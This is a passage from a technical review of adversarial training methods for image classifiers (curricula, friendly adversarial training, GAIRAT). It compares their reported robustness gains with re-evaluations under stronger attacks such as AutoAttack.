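| Wide ResNet | Rising steps | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training gains 2.4 and 2.9 points under PGD-20, but only 0.9 and 0.5 under the CW loss. Increasing the number of attack steps during training makes almost no difference under PGD-20 and does worse than plain PGD under CW.

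Robust overfitting may explain part of the gain. According to Pang and colleagues' survey of training settings, neither Wang nor Mądry stopped training early. Plain PGD training uses full-strength attacks throughout, while the dynamic schedule reaches a threshold of zero only for the last 20 epochs. The plain network therefore had far longer to overfit to strong attacks.

### Limiting the difficulty of each altered image

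Sitawarin and colleagues put these schemes into one form, in which the attack maximizes the loss subject to a limit λ on some measure of difficulty ψ:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi(x+\delta)\le\lambda$$

Raising λ during training makes the attack stronger. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (2020) first presented this idea, and the same group later developed two versions that use different measures.

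P-SAT stops PGD on an image once the highest wrong-class probability exceeds the correct-class probability by more than λ, which rises from 0 to 1 over training. This gap is −1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, 0 at the decision boundary, and 1 when it gives a wrong class a probability of 1. Early in training, the attack therefore stops just after the image is misclassified. An image that the network classifies confidently usually takes more steps to reach the limit, whereas its small gradient could end Wang's attack after one step.

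With two classes, the limit on the gap is the same as a cap on the cross-entropy:

$$L \le -\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

The cap is 0.69 at λ = 0 and 1.39 at λ = 0.5, and there is no cap at λ = 1. With more classes, the cap depends on the leading wrong class and changes during the attack, so stopping at the cap gives only an approximate solution.

H-SAT measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Larger budgets make the training loss less smooth, and Sitawarin and colleagues expected a smoother loss to improve accuracy on new images. At each attack step, H-SAT alters only the share λ of the batch with the smallest eigenvalues. Calculating the eigenvalues exactly would take too long, so H-SAT uses estimates, which have a rank correlation of just over 0.6 with the true values. Even with these estimates,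 training takes about 50% longer. Curvature is also an ambiguous measure of difficulty, because it is low both when the network is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong.

Both methods reached flatter regions of the loss, but the benefit for new images is less clear. The gap between training and test robustness was 2.42 ± 0.18 points for plain PGD training and 2.33 ± 0.24 for P-SAT, a difference well within the margin of error.

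### What AutoAttack left of the gains

Sitawarin and colleagues retrained several methods, kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation data, and tested it with AutoAttack. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 80.67 / 45.19 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 60.77 / 24.54 |
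| Dynamic | 81.83 / 42.97 | 86.72 / 45.38 | 54.65 / 20.85 | 54.71 / 20.35 |
| H-SAT | 81.85 / 44.88 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 56.64 / 22.25 | 61.33 / 25.43 |
| P-SAT | 83.99 / 44.54 | 86.84 / 50.75 | 57.90 / 22.93 | 62.95 / 24.56 |

Dynamic training is one to four points less robust than plain PGD training in every column, so these runs did not reproduce its original advantage on CIFAR-10. A competitor ran them, but with Wang's published threshold schedule. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, dynamic training still led plain PGD, 92.24% to 85.47%. Part of that lead comes from a weak baseline, since Mądry's own network scores 88.50%.

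P-SAT always raises clean accuracy, by 0.7 to 6.1 points, while its robust accuracy ranges from 0.7 points below plain PGD to 1.0 above. Sitawarin and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for these figures. Pang and colleagues got 52.19% robust accuracy from plain PGD on a WRN-34-10, above P-SAT's 50.75%. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore better supported than any gain in robust accuracy.

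The same tests included Cheng and colleagues' Customized Adversarial Training, retrained with its published code. It scored 34.78% on the WRN-34-10, less than half the 73% they reported for a Wide ResNet under PGD-20.

Curricula helped most where plain training did poorly. Sitawarin and colleagues found that plain PGD training on MNIST at ε = 0.45 produced a network that gave the same output for every image, whatever optimizer, learning rate or random seed they tried. Dynamic training reached 65.71% robust accuracy and P-SAT reached 58.50%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, H-SAT raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 28.00% to 35.45% and clean accuracy from 49.10% to 69.10%. But on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, P-SAT raised clean accuracy by 11 points and lowered robust accuracy by three.

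### Order or average strength

A curriculum changes the order of the attacks, but it also makes them weaker on average. Weaker attacks by themselves tend to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as Gowal and colleagues found when they trained with fewer steps. P-SAT's results with the ResNet-20 fit that pattern on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where both accuracies rose.

Cai and colleagues came closest to a direct test by training on attacks of mixed strengths with and without the curriculum. The curriculum was 26 points better with rounding and 36 points worse without it. The two setups also differ in average attack strength, because the curriculum's early lessons include only the weakest attacks.

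Pang and colleagues' controlled experiments give little support to the idea that the order of attack strengths matters. Warming up the perturbation budget made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. They also tested the schedule from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which stops PGD soon after the predicted label flips and allows one more step from epoch 40 and another from epoch 70. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.60%. Delaying the second extra step to epoch 100 lowered AutoAttack accuracy further, to 46.04%. Attacks that were weaker on average would produce the same changes, whatever their order.

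Theoretical work is divided on curricula. Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, treat the altered images at successive updates as samples from a changing distribution and derive error bounds that favour a curriculum. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove that models trained on hard examples generalize worse than models trained on easy ones and that the difference grows with the budget, which would favour easier examples in any order.

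The best evidence that timing itself matters comes from fine-tuning. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Stanford Cars, raising the budget gradually from epoch 5 to epoch 25 worked far better than jumping to full strength at epoch 12. The two schedules had similar average budgets over the 50 epochs (70% and 76% of the target), so average strength cannot explain the difference. But both went from weak to strong, so the result supports changing the budget gradually more than it supports starting with weak attacks. A direct test of order would be to train from scratch on the same attacks in rising, falling and shuffled order of strength, but no one seems to have published one.

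## Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack once it succeeds

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack on each training image at, or shortly after, the first step that makes the network misclassify it. The attacks therefore get longer and stronger as the network becomes harder to fool, without a preset schedule. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TRADES) introduced the method in 2020 and concluded that it raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues independently developed a similar rule, and Pang and colleagues trace the idea to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition.

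### The complaint about full-strength PGD

PGD keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has flipped. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. After about six of ten steps, many altered points are well across the decision boundary, and by the tenth they lie among the unaltered points of the other class. The network then has to give different labels to points that are close together. Zhang and colleagues call this *cross-over mixture* and blame it for PGD training's low clean accuracy and its failures at large budgets.

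To look for the same effect in a real network, they trained an eight-layer convolutional network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. The two classes were separate for unaltered images and overlapped heavily after PGD-20. The classes overlapped much less when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

These plots illustrate the complaint but don't test it. An attack succeeds by making the network respond to a bird as it would to a deer, so some overlap in the late layers is unavoidable. The pixels barely change at a budget of 8/255, and a network with different weights could still tell the attacked birds from deer. The network had also learned from unaltered images first, and attacks disrupt such networks most.

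Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker only needs a confident error, so training on the highest possible loss prepares the network for the wrong attack. Robey and colleagues later started from a similar observation, but they use their BETA attack to train on the error with the largest margin, while FAT looks for one with a small margin.

### The changed inner problem

FAT keeps the outer minimization and replaces the inner maximization with a second minimization:

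$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x+\delta,\,y)-\min_j L(x+\delta,\,j)\ge\rho$$

The constraint requires the loss for the correct label y to exceed the loss for the network's preferred label by at least ρ, so if ρ is positive, the network must misclassify the image. With cross-entropy, the difference between the two losses equals the difference between the two logits, so the margin loss must be at least ρ. Among the images that meet this constraint, FAT's objective selects the one with the lowest loss. If no allowed change produces such an image, the network trains on the highest-loss image, as in ordinary PGD training.

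With two classes and ρ = 0.5, the correct class has a probability of 0.38 on the friendly image, and the cross-entropy is 0.97. A full attack might lower the probability to 0.05 and raise the loss to 3.00. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p_y, which is 0.62 for the friendly image and 0.95 for the fully attacked one. Friendly images therefore also have less influence on the weight updates.

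On the method's code page, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this a "min-min" formulation and invite other researchers to attack the trained networks.

### PGD-K-τ

The algorithm that approximates this problem is PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps allowed after an error:

1. Start at the unaltered image or, for TRADES, at the image plus the usual faint noise.
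2. Check the network's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is zero, stop and return the current image.
3. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
4. Take one ordinary PGD step, which raises the loss, and clip the result to the budget.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the attack has already taken K steps.

Suppose K = 10 and the label flips at the third PGD step and stays wrong. The probabilities might develop like this:

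| Steps taken | Correct class | Leading wrong class | Cross-entropy | Setting that returns this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.36 | |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.54 | |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.76 | |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1.02 | τ = 0 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.35 | τ = 1 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.71 | τ = 2 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 3.51 | τ = 7 or more |

With τ = 0, the attack stops at the first error, so an image that the network already misclassifies is not attacked. With τ = K, every image gets all K steps, which is ordinary PGD training.

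The algorithm only loosely matches the stated problem. It returns an early error on PGD's path rather than searching the ball for the error with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues describe τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but that product is a distance in pixel values, while ρ is a difference in loss. One extra step may change the margin much more on one image than on another.

Stopping early also lowers the budget an image receives. The FAT paper's usual step size is 0.007, or 1.8 levels on the 0–255 scale, so three steps from the original image move a pixel by at most 5.4 of the eight levels allowed. This makes FAT similar to the methods that give each image its own budget. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT and shares several authors with the FAT paper, groups FAT with MMA and Customized Adversarial Training because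 all three adapt the attack to whether the network is already wrong.

### Choosing τ, and the computation saved

Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every τ from 0 to 10, five times each. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off once τ was above about 2, so they recommend values from 0 to 3. They measured robustness with FGSM, PGD of up to 100 steps and the CW loss, but not with AutoAttack. The plateau shows that extra steps stop helping against those attacks, but they may still help against stronger ones.

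FAT also needs fewer backward passes, because many attacks end before step K. The average number per image rises during training, so the reduction is greatest early on. The average also jumps slightly at each cut in the learning rate, when the network suddenly becomes more robust. An image that the attack never causes the network to misclassify takes all K steps, so if half the training images withstand a ten-step attack, the average is at least five.

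The rising step count acts as an automatic curriculum. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues add a scheduled curriculum, starting τ at 0 and raising it by one at epochs 50 and 90.

### Larger budgets

If cross-over mixture makes large budgets fail, stopping the attack early should help. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested them mainly at 8/255. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose slightly as the budget grew, then dropped sharply beyond about 0.06. FAT kept both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD much higher, although with τ = 3 it also declined beyond 0.09. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, standard adversarial training failed beyond 0.03.

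FAT approaches these budgets only on images that resist the early attack steps. The step size in this experiment was a tenth of the budget, so with a budget of 0.12, an attack that stops after three steps moves a pixel by at most 0.036.

The results are also less favourable under the CW loss, where both FAT and standard training did poorly above a training budget of about 0.075. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy and the CW loss pushing an image in different directions, so training on more PGD examples need not help against CW attacks. A network that improves only against the loss it was trained on has the same weakness as Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained network.

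### Results on Wide ResNets

Zhang and colleagues then applied early stopping to standard training, TRADES and MART. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent at a test budget of about 8/255. The FAT figures are medians over three or five runs at the last epoch:

| Network | Training | Training ε | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-32-10 | Standard (Mądry) | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
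| WRN-32-10 | FAT | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| WRN-32-10 | FAT | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 8/255 | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for MART | 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
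| WRN-34-10 | FAT for MART | 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

At a training budget of 8/255, FAT adds 1.7 to 2.8 points of clean accuracy and changes accuracy under PGD-20 by less than 0.7 points. Doubling the budget raises accuracy under PGD-20 but removes most or all of the gain in clean accuracy. With MART at 8/255, FAT lowers accuracy under CW by 1.4 points but barely lowers it under PGD-20.

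Zhang and colleagues copied the standard-training row from Wang and colleagues, so it doesn't come from a run with matching settings. The settings matter because overfitting late in standard training lowers robustness by several points.

### What the bound on adversarial risk proves

Zhang and colleagues justify FAT with an upper bound on the adversarial risk, the share of images for which some allowed change causes an error:

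$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,L(f(X),Y)+\mathbb{E}\,L^*(f(X'),Y)$$

$$L^*=\begin{cases}\min L+\rho & \text{if an allowed change causes an error}\\ \max L & \text{if none does}\end{cases}$$

The minimum is taken over the changes that cause an error. The theorem requires a loss of at least 1 wherever the network is wrong. Cross-entropy with natural logarithms guarantees only ln 2, about 0.69, so dividing it by ln 2 meets the requirement. If an image has any error within the budget, even its lowest-loss error adds at least 1 to the second term. That term alone therefore counts every non-robust image at least once, and the inequality holds with slack.

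For small ρ, the bound is also tighter than one built on the highest loss, because the lowest loss among the errors is smaller. But a tight bound for a fixed classifier is not necessarily a good guide for changing that classifier. Suppose a two-class network's outputs vary continuously with its input, and it classifies the original image correctly. If the ball contains an error with a logit gap of at least ρ, it also contains a point where the gap is exactly ρ. The lowest loss that meets FAT's constraint is then always ln(1 + e^ρ), whether errors fill 1% of the ball or 90%.

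An update on that point pushes the boundary outwards in one place. Suppose all changes between five and eight levels in some direction cause errors. Training on the error at five levels may move the boundary to 5.2, leaving the errors beyond it. Repeated updates could eventually remove all the errors in this direction, much as MMA moves the boundary outwards, but errors in other directions remain until PGD's path reaches them. The theorem does not cover whether training ever removes them.

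It also assumes exact minima and maxima. If PGD-K-τ fails to find a misclassified image when one exists, it returns a correctly classified image whose loss may be well below 1, and the computed value is no longer an upper bound.

### Tests with stronger attacks

Pang and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three versions of FAT and kept all other settings the same. They raised τ by one at each of two epochs and chose the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The figures are in per cent:

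| Epochs at which τ rises | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

Clean accuracy rises by three to four points, while PGD-10 accuracy falls by less than one point and AutoAttack accuracy falls by about two to two and a half. Among the three FAT runs, the second schedule has the highest PGD-10 accuracy, but its AutoAttack accuracy is half a point lower than the first schedule's, so PGD-10 is also a poor guide for choosing the schedule.

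The GAIRAT paper compared FAT with standard training on a WRN-32-10 and reported both the best and the last checkpoint, under PGD-20 and the more intensive PGD+:

| Checkpoint | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Best | FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| Last | Standard | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| Last | FAT | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |

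At the best checkpoint, switching the evaluation attack from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points for standard training and 5.1 points for FAT, while repeated runs vary by only about 0.2 points. Nearly all of FAT's disadvantage was therefore missed when evaluating with PGD-20. One possible reason is that the best checkpoint came from a stage when τ was still low and the network had seen few images far beyond the boundary.

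At the last checkpoint, the two methods are almost equally robust, which agrees with the original paper. But by then standard training has lost five points to the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. FAT falls well short of the robustness that standard training reaches when it is stopped at the right time.

The networks in these tests use FAT with the ordinary cross-entropy objective. A WRN-34-10 from the FAT paper does better on RobustBench, with 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack. TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08%. The WRN-34-10's scores fit the version of FAT for TRADES trained at 16/255. Stopping the attack early therefore doesn't always weaken a network or mask its gradients, but this network's clean accuracy is no higher than that of TRADES.

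In these tests, FAT gains accuracy but loses some robustness, contrary to the claim that it loses none. It can still be a reasonable trade. In Pang and colleagues' first schedule, FAT gains 4.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.9 points under AutoAttack. When Gowal and colleagues cut the attack from ten steps to two, they gained about three points and lost about three, though on a different network. In the GAIRAT paper's best-checkpoint results, however, FAT gains 2.2 points and loses 5.1.

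*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, a later paper that shares several authors with the FAT paper, makes a slightly softer version of the original claim. It says that FAT has better clean accuracy with "near-zero or little degradation of robustness", and conjectures that a trade-off between the two is not inevitable. That description fits the PGD-20 results and the last checkpoints, but not the five-point loss under PGD+ in the same table.

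### Later variants

The best support for early stopping under AutoAttack comes from Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. They combined it with TRADES and with their own method, ARoW, a relative of TRADES that applies a stronger penalty to vulnerable images. Each attack runs for two steps after the first error, up to the usual maximum. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, where λ sets the strength of ARoW's penalty:

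| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.68 | 49.63 |
| TRADES-FAT | 82.96 | 52.76 | 49.83 |
| ARoW, λ = 5 | 82.53 | 55.08 | 51.33 |
| ARoW, λ = 3 | 84.65 | 54.23 | 50.11 |
| ARoW, λ = 2.5 | 85.30 | 53.80 | 49.66 |
| ARoW-FAT | 86.21 | 53.37 | 50.07 |

ARoW-FAT has 3.7 points higher clean accuracy than ARoW at λ = 5, but is 1.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Lowering λ makes a similar trade without early stopping, so the comparison with ARoW at λ = 3 is more informative. ARoW-FAT is as robust as that version and 1.6 points more accurate on unaltered images, well above the standard errors of 0.2 or less. Other settings may differ between these runs, but early stopping seems to give a better trade-off than a weaker penalty alone. With TRADES, the gains are only 0.6 and 0.2 points, and the second is within the noise.

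Other researchers have adopted FAT for its balance of clean and robust accuracy. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to represent adversarial training among several defences, partly because it works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) finds that changing the perturbation strength on images near the decision boundary, which FAT attacks most weakly, alters clean accuracy but leaves robustness almost unchanged. Its method, RAAT, extends PGD training and improves both clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over three runs. FAT may lose robustness because it weakens the attack on every image whose predicted label flips before the last step, including images well away from the boundary.

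Stopping early is much safer in a test attack than in training, because a test attack only has to make the model predict the wrong label. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that three widely used attack libraries still run every step of PGD without checking for an error. The paper's method stops at the first error, and also when the attack returns to an earlier point. PGD with a fixed step size is deterministic after its random start, so from then on the attack would repeat the same path forever without succeeding. On several ImageNet models, the method often needed about a tenth as many steps as standard PGD, with no loss of attack strength.

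## Weighting examples by how easily they are attacked: GAIRAT and its failure

FAT varies how far the attack goes on each image. Several of the same researchers then developed GAIRAT, which keeps the attack at full strength and varies how much each attacked image counts in the training loss (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*). In their main test, GAIRAT beat standard PGD training by almost six points of robust accuracy. When other researchers tested it with AutoAttack, it did eight to ten points worse.

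### The argument from limited capacity

A ResNet-18 can fit every unaltered training image in CIFAR-10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on attacked images for 100 epochs, and none fitted those images fully. Adding parameters lowered the training error only a little, while allowing slightly larger perturbations raised it a lot. They conclude that adversarial training uses far more of a network's capacity than standard training, because the prediction must stay constant throughout a ball around each image.

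They also argue that the region to be smoothed is exponentially large, and give its size as (1 + ε) to the power of the number of pixel values. But the volume of an ℓ∞ ball is (2ε) to that power, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a vanishingly small fraction of the space of possible images. The measured training errors are better evidence for the capacity claim.

If a network's capacity is limited, training should focus it on the images that shape the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call an image "attackable" if PGD changes its predicted label in a few steps and "guarded" if PGD needs many steps or fails. They plotted the logits of 1,000 training images per class in two dimensions, and the attackable images mostly lay near the border between classes. This is a weak check, because the predicted label of an image whose top two logits are nearly equal will usually flip sooner anyway.

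They used the same idea to explain robust overfitting. During standard training, the number of guarded images grows, and it jumps when the learning rate is first cut. The guarded images then dominate the average loss, and the network learns little from the few attackable ones.

Cross-entropy already gives hard images more weight to some extent. An image with a correct-class probability of 0.1 produces a gradient on its correct logit nine times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that adversarial training weakens this signal, because the network learns to avoid high losses on attacked images and the size of the loss no longer separates important images from unimportant ones. They call this the "blocking effect" and therefore measure difficulty in attack steps instead.

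### From a step count to a weight

GAIRAT gets its measure, κ, from the training attack itself:

1. Start with κ = 0.
2. Before each of the K PGD steps, check the prediction. If it is correct, add one to κ.
3. Take the step whether or not the prediction was correct.
4. After K steps, return the altered image and κ.

An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0, and an image that it classifies correctly at every check has κ = K. The last check comes before the last step, so an image that becomes misclassified only on the final step also has κ = K. Counting adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the network at every step.

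The weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where λ shifts the curve. An infinite λ gives every image the same weight, which is standard training. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the settings for the main experiment, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(2κ−10)):

| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

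An image with κ = 0 therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one with κ = 10. Training divides each weight by the total for the batch. Suppose half the images in a batch have κ = 10, a quarter have κ = 5 and a quarter have κ = 0. The half with κ = 10 then supplies only 0.006% of the total weight, so GAIRAT effectively stops training on images that withstand the attack.

The step counts are not very informative early in training, so GAIRAT weights all images equally during an initial burn-in period. In the main experiment, this period lasted for 60 of 120 epochs and ended when the learning rate first fell. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had no theory for the shape of the weight function. They tried a straight line, a gentler curve and the tanh formula, and kept the tanh formula because it gave the best accuracy under PGD-20.

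### The reported gains

The main experiment used a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10. The figures are median accuracies over five runs, in per cent. GAIR-FAT combines the weights with friendly adversarial training:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
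| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gains 5.9 points under PGD-20 and 4.3 under PGD+, and loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy. GAIR-FAT seems to improve on standard training in every column. Repeated runs varied by about 0.6 points at most, so these gains are not due to chance.

The same table contains signs of trouble for GAIRAT. When the attack changes from PGD-20 to PGD+, standard training loses about 0.7 points of accuracy at either checkpoint, but GAIRAT loses 2.2 at the best checkpoint and 3.4 at the last. A version built on TRADES has a larger drop, from 63.32% to 56.77% at its best checkpoint on a WRN-34-10, while plain TRADES drops from 56.43% to 54.33%.

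The evidence on robust overfitting is also mixed. Under PGD+, GAIRAT loses 5.3 points between the best and last checkpoints and standard training loses 5.2, so the weights did not reduce the late decline on this network.

In an appendix, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that a CW attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks to around 40%, whether they were trained with GAIRAT or with standard training. On those figures, GAIRAT had no clear advantage under CW. They blamed a mismatch between training on PGD and testing with CW, and left it for future work. The main results include no CW test.

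### Multiplying the logits by ten

Within months, Hitaj and colleagues changed one line of the test attack to multiply the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the cross-entropy. This scaling changes the loss that PGD maximizes but leaves the network's predictions the same.

Scaling the logits by a constant of 10 lowered the accuracy of GAIRAT's last checkpoint from 53.76% under ordinary PGD-20 to 43.89%, close to the 43.27% measured under PGD+. For standard training and FAT, however, the attack did the most damage when the logits were unscaled. The success of scaling therefore depends on something particular to GAIRAT, and scaling does not make the attack stronger in general.

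The comparison is flawed because its two figures may come from different networks. The 53.76% is a median over five runs, copied into the results table from the original paper, while Hitaj and colleagues measured the 43.89% themselves. But runs of GAIRAT differed by only about half a point, so a change of network cannot account for a drop of about ten points.

The drop removes GAIRAT's lead. GAIRAT's last checkpoint scores 43.89% under PGD+, below the 46.08% of standard training's last checkpoint and more than seven points below standard training's best checkpoint.

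### Results under AutoAttack

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but two later teams did, on GAIRAT networks that they trained themselves. One was Yang and colleagues, who used GAIRAT as a baseline for ARoW. The other was Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. Both averaged three runs on CIFAR-10 and chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD. The PGD column shows 20 steps for Yang and 100 for Kanai, and all figures are in per cent:

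| Team and network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, WRN-34-10 | Standard | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| Yang, WRN-34-10 | GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 |
| Yang, ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.42 | 53.48 | 49.30 |
| Yang, ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 81.09 | 64.89 | 41.35 |
| Kanai, WRN-34-10 | Standard | 85.6 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Kanai, WRN-34-10 | GAIRAT | 83.0 | 62.9 | 41.8 |
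| Kanai, ResNet-18 | Standard | 81.6 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| Kanai, ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 78.7 | 62.0 | 37.7 |

GAIRAT leads by 8 to 11 points under PGD but trails by 8 to 10 under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is also lower in every comparison. The spread between runs is at most one point.

Kanai and colleagues used λ = 3, which makes the weights much less extreme. An image with κ = 10 has a weight of 0.018, about 400 times its weight in the original setting. The method failed about as badly, so the extreme original weights are not the only cause of the failure.

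GAIRAT loses robustness on other datasets too. On SVHN, Kanai and colleagues measured its accuracy at 60.4% under PGD and 37.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% and 45.6% for standard training. In both teams' CIFAR-100 tests, GAIRAT was less accurate than standard training even under PGD.

Yang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's four components separately on their Wide ResNets, which helps to locate the problem. Accuracies are in per cent:

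| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on cross-entropy | 67.27 | 58.38 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 63.14 | 56.07 |
| APGD on the DLR loss | 46.48 | 55.17 |
| FAB | 49.35 | 56.69 |
| Square Attack | 55.19 | 63.50 |

GAIRAT's accuracy is seven to nine points higher than ARoW's under the two cross-entropy attacks and seven to nine points lower under the other three. APGD uses the same search with both losses, yet replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by almost 17 points and ARoW's by only one.

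Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers GAIRAT's accuracy more than PGD does. Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a symptom of gradient masking, but a poor choice of loss for PGD would explain it equally well, because Square Attack normally optimizes a difference of logits instead of the cross-entropy.

### Why the networks are less robust

GAIRAT's weights made the networks less robust, and PGD on the cross-entropy failed to detect this. These two problems need separate explanations.

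To investigate the loss of robustness, Kanai and colleagues measured the logit margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one) on attacked training images at the end of training. After standard training, the margins formed two groups, one of easy images with wide margins and one of difficult images with margins near zero. After GAIRAT, they formed a single group near zero. The average margin was 6.96 after standard training and 0.72 after GAIRAT on the Wide ResNet, and 3.66 and 0.26 on the ResNet-18.

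GAIRAT was meant to widen the margins of difficult images, but it left them narrow and also narrowed the wide margins of easy ones. One simple explanation is that an image's weight drops once it withstands the training attack, so the loss then does little to keep its margin wide.

A narrow logit margin is not a weakness in itself. Dividing all the logits by ten makes every margin ten times narrower without moving the decision boundary. What matters is the margin compared with how fast the logits can change. If L_k is the most that logit k can change per unit of pixel change, an image is safe from every allowed change when

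$$z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k \;\ge\; \big(L_y + \max_k L_k\big)\,\varepsilon$$

L is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues used the size of each logit's gradient at the image instead. With most of the weighting methods they tested, more images failed this condition than with standard training. The gradient-based condition gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, but methods with many failing images also did badly under AutoAttack.

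The count κ may have made the problem worse, because it comes from PGD on the cross-entropy, the attack that overestimates GAIRAT's robustness. If that attack misses an error close to an image, the image gets a high κ and almost no weight, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. As the attack finds fewer of the network's errors, more images would lose their weight this way. No published experiment seems to have tested for this feedback loop, for example by computing κ with a CW attack.

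### Why PGD missed the errors

Close logits can mislead an attack on the cross-entropy. Besides pushing the correct class's logit down, this attack pushes up a weighted average of the wrong classes' logits, in which class i has the weight

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}}$$

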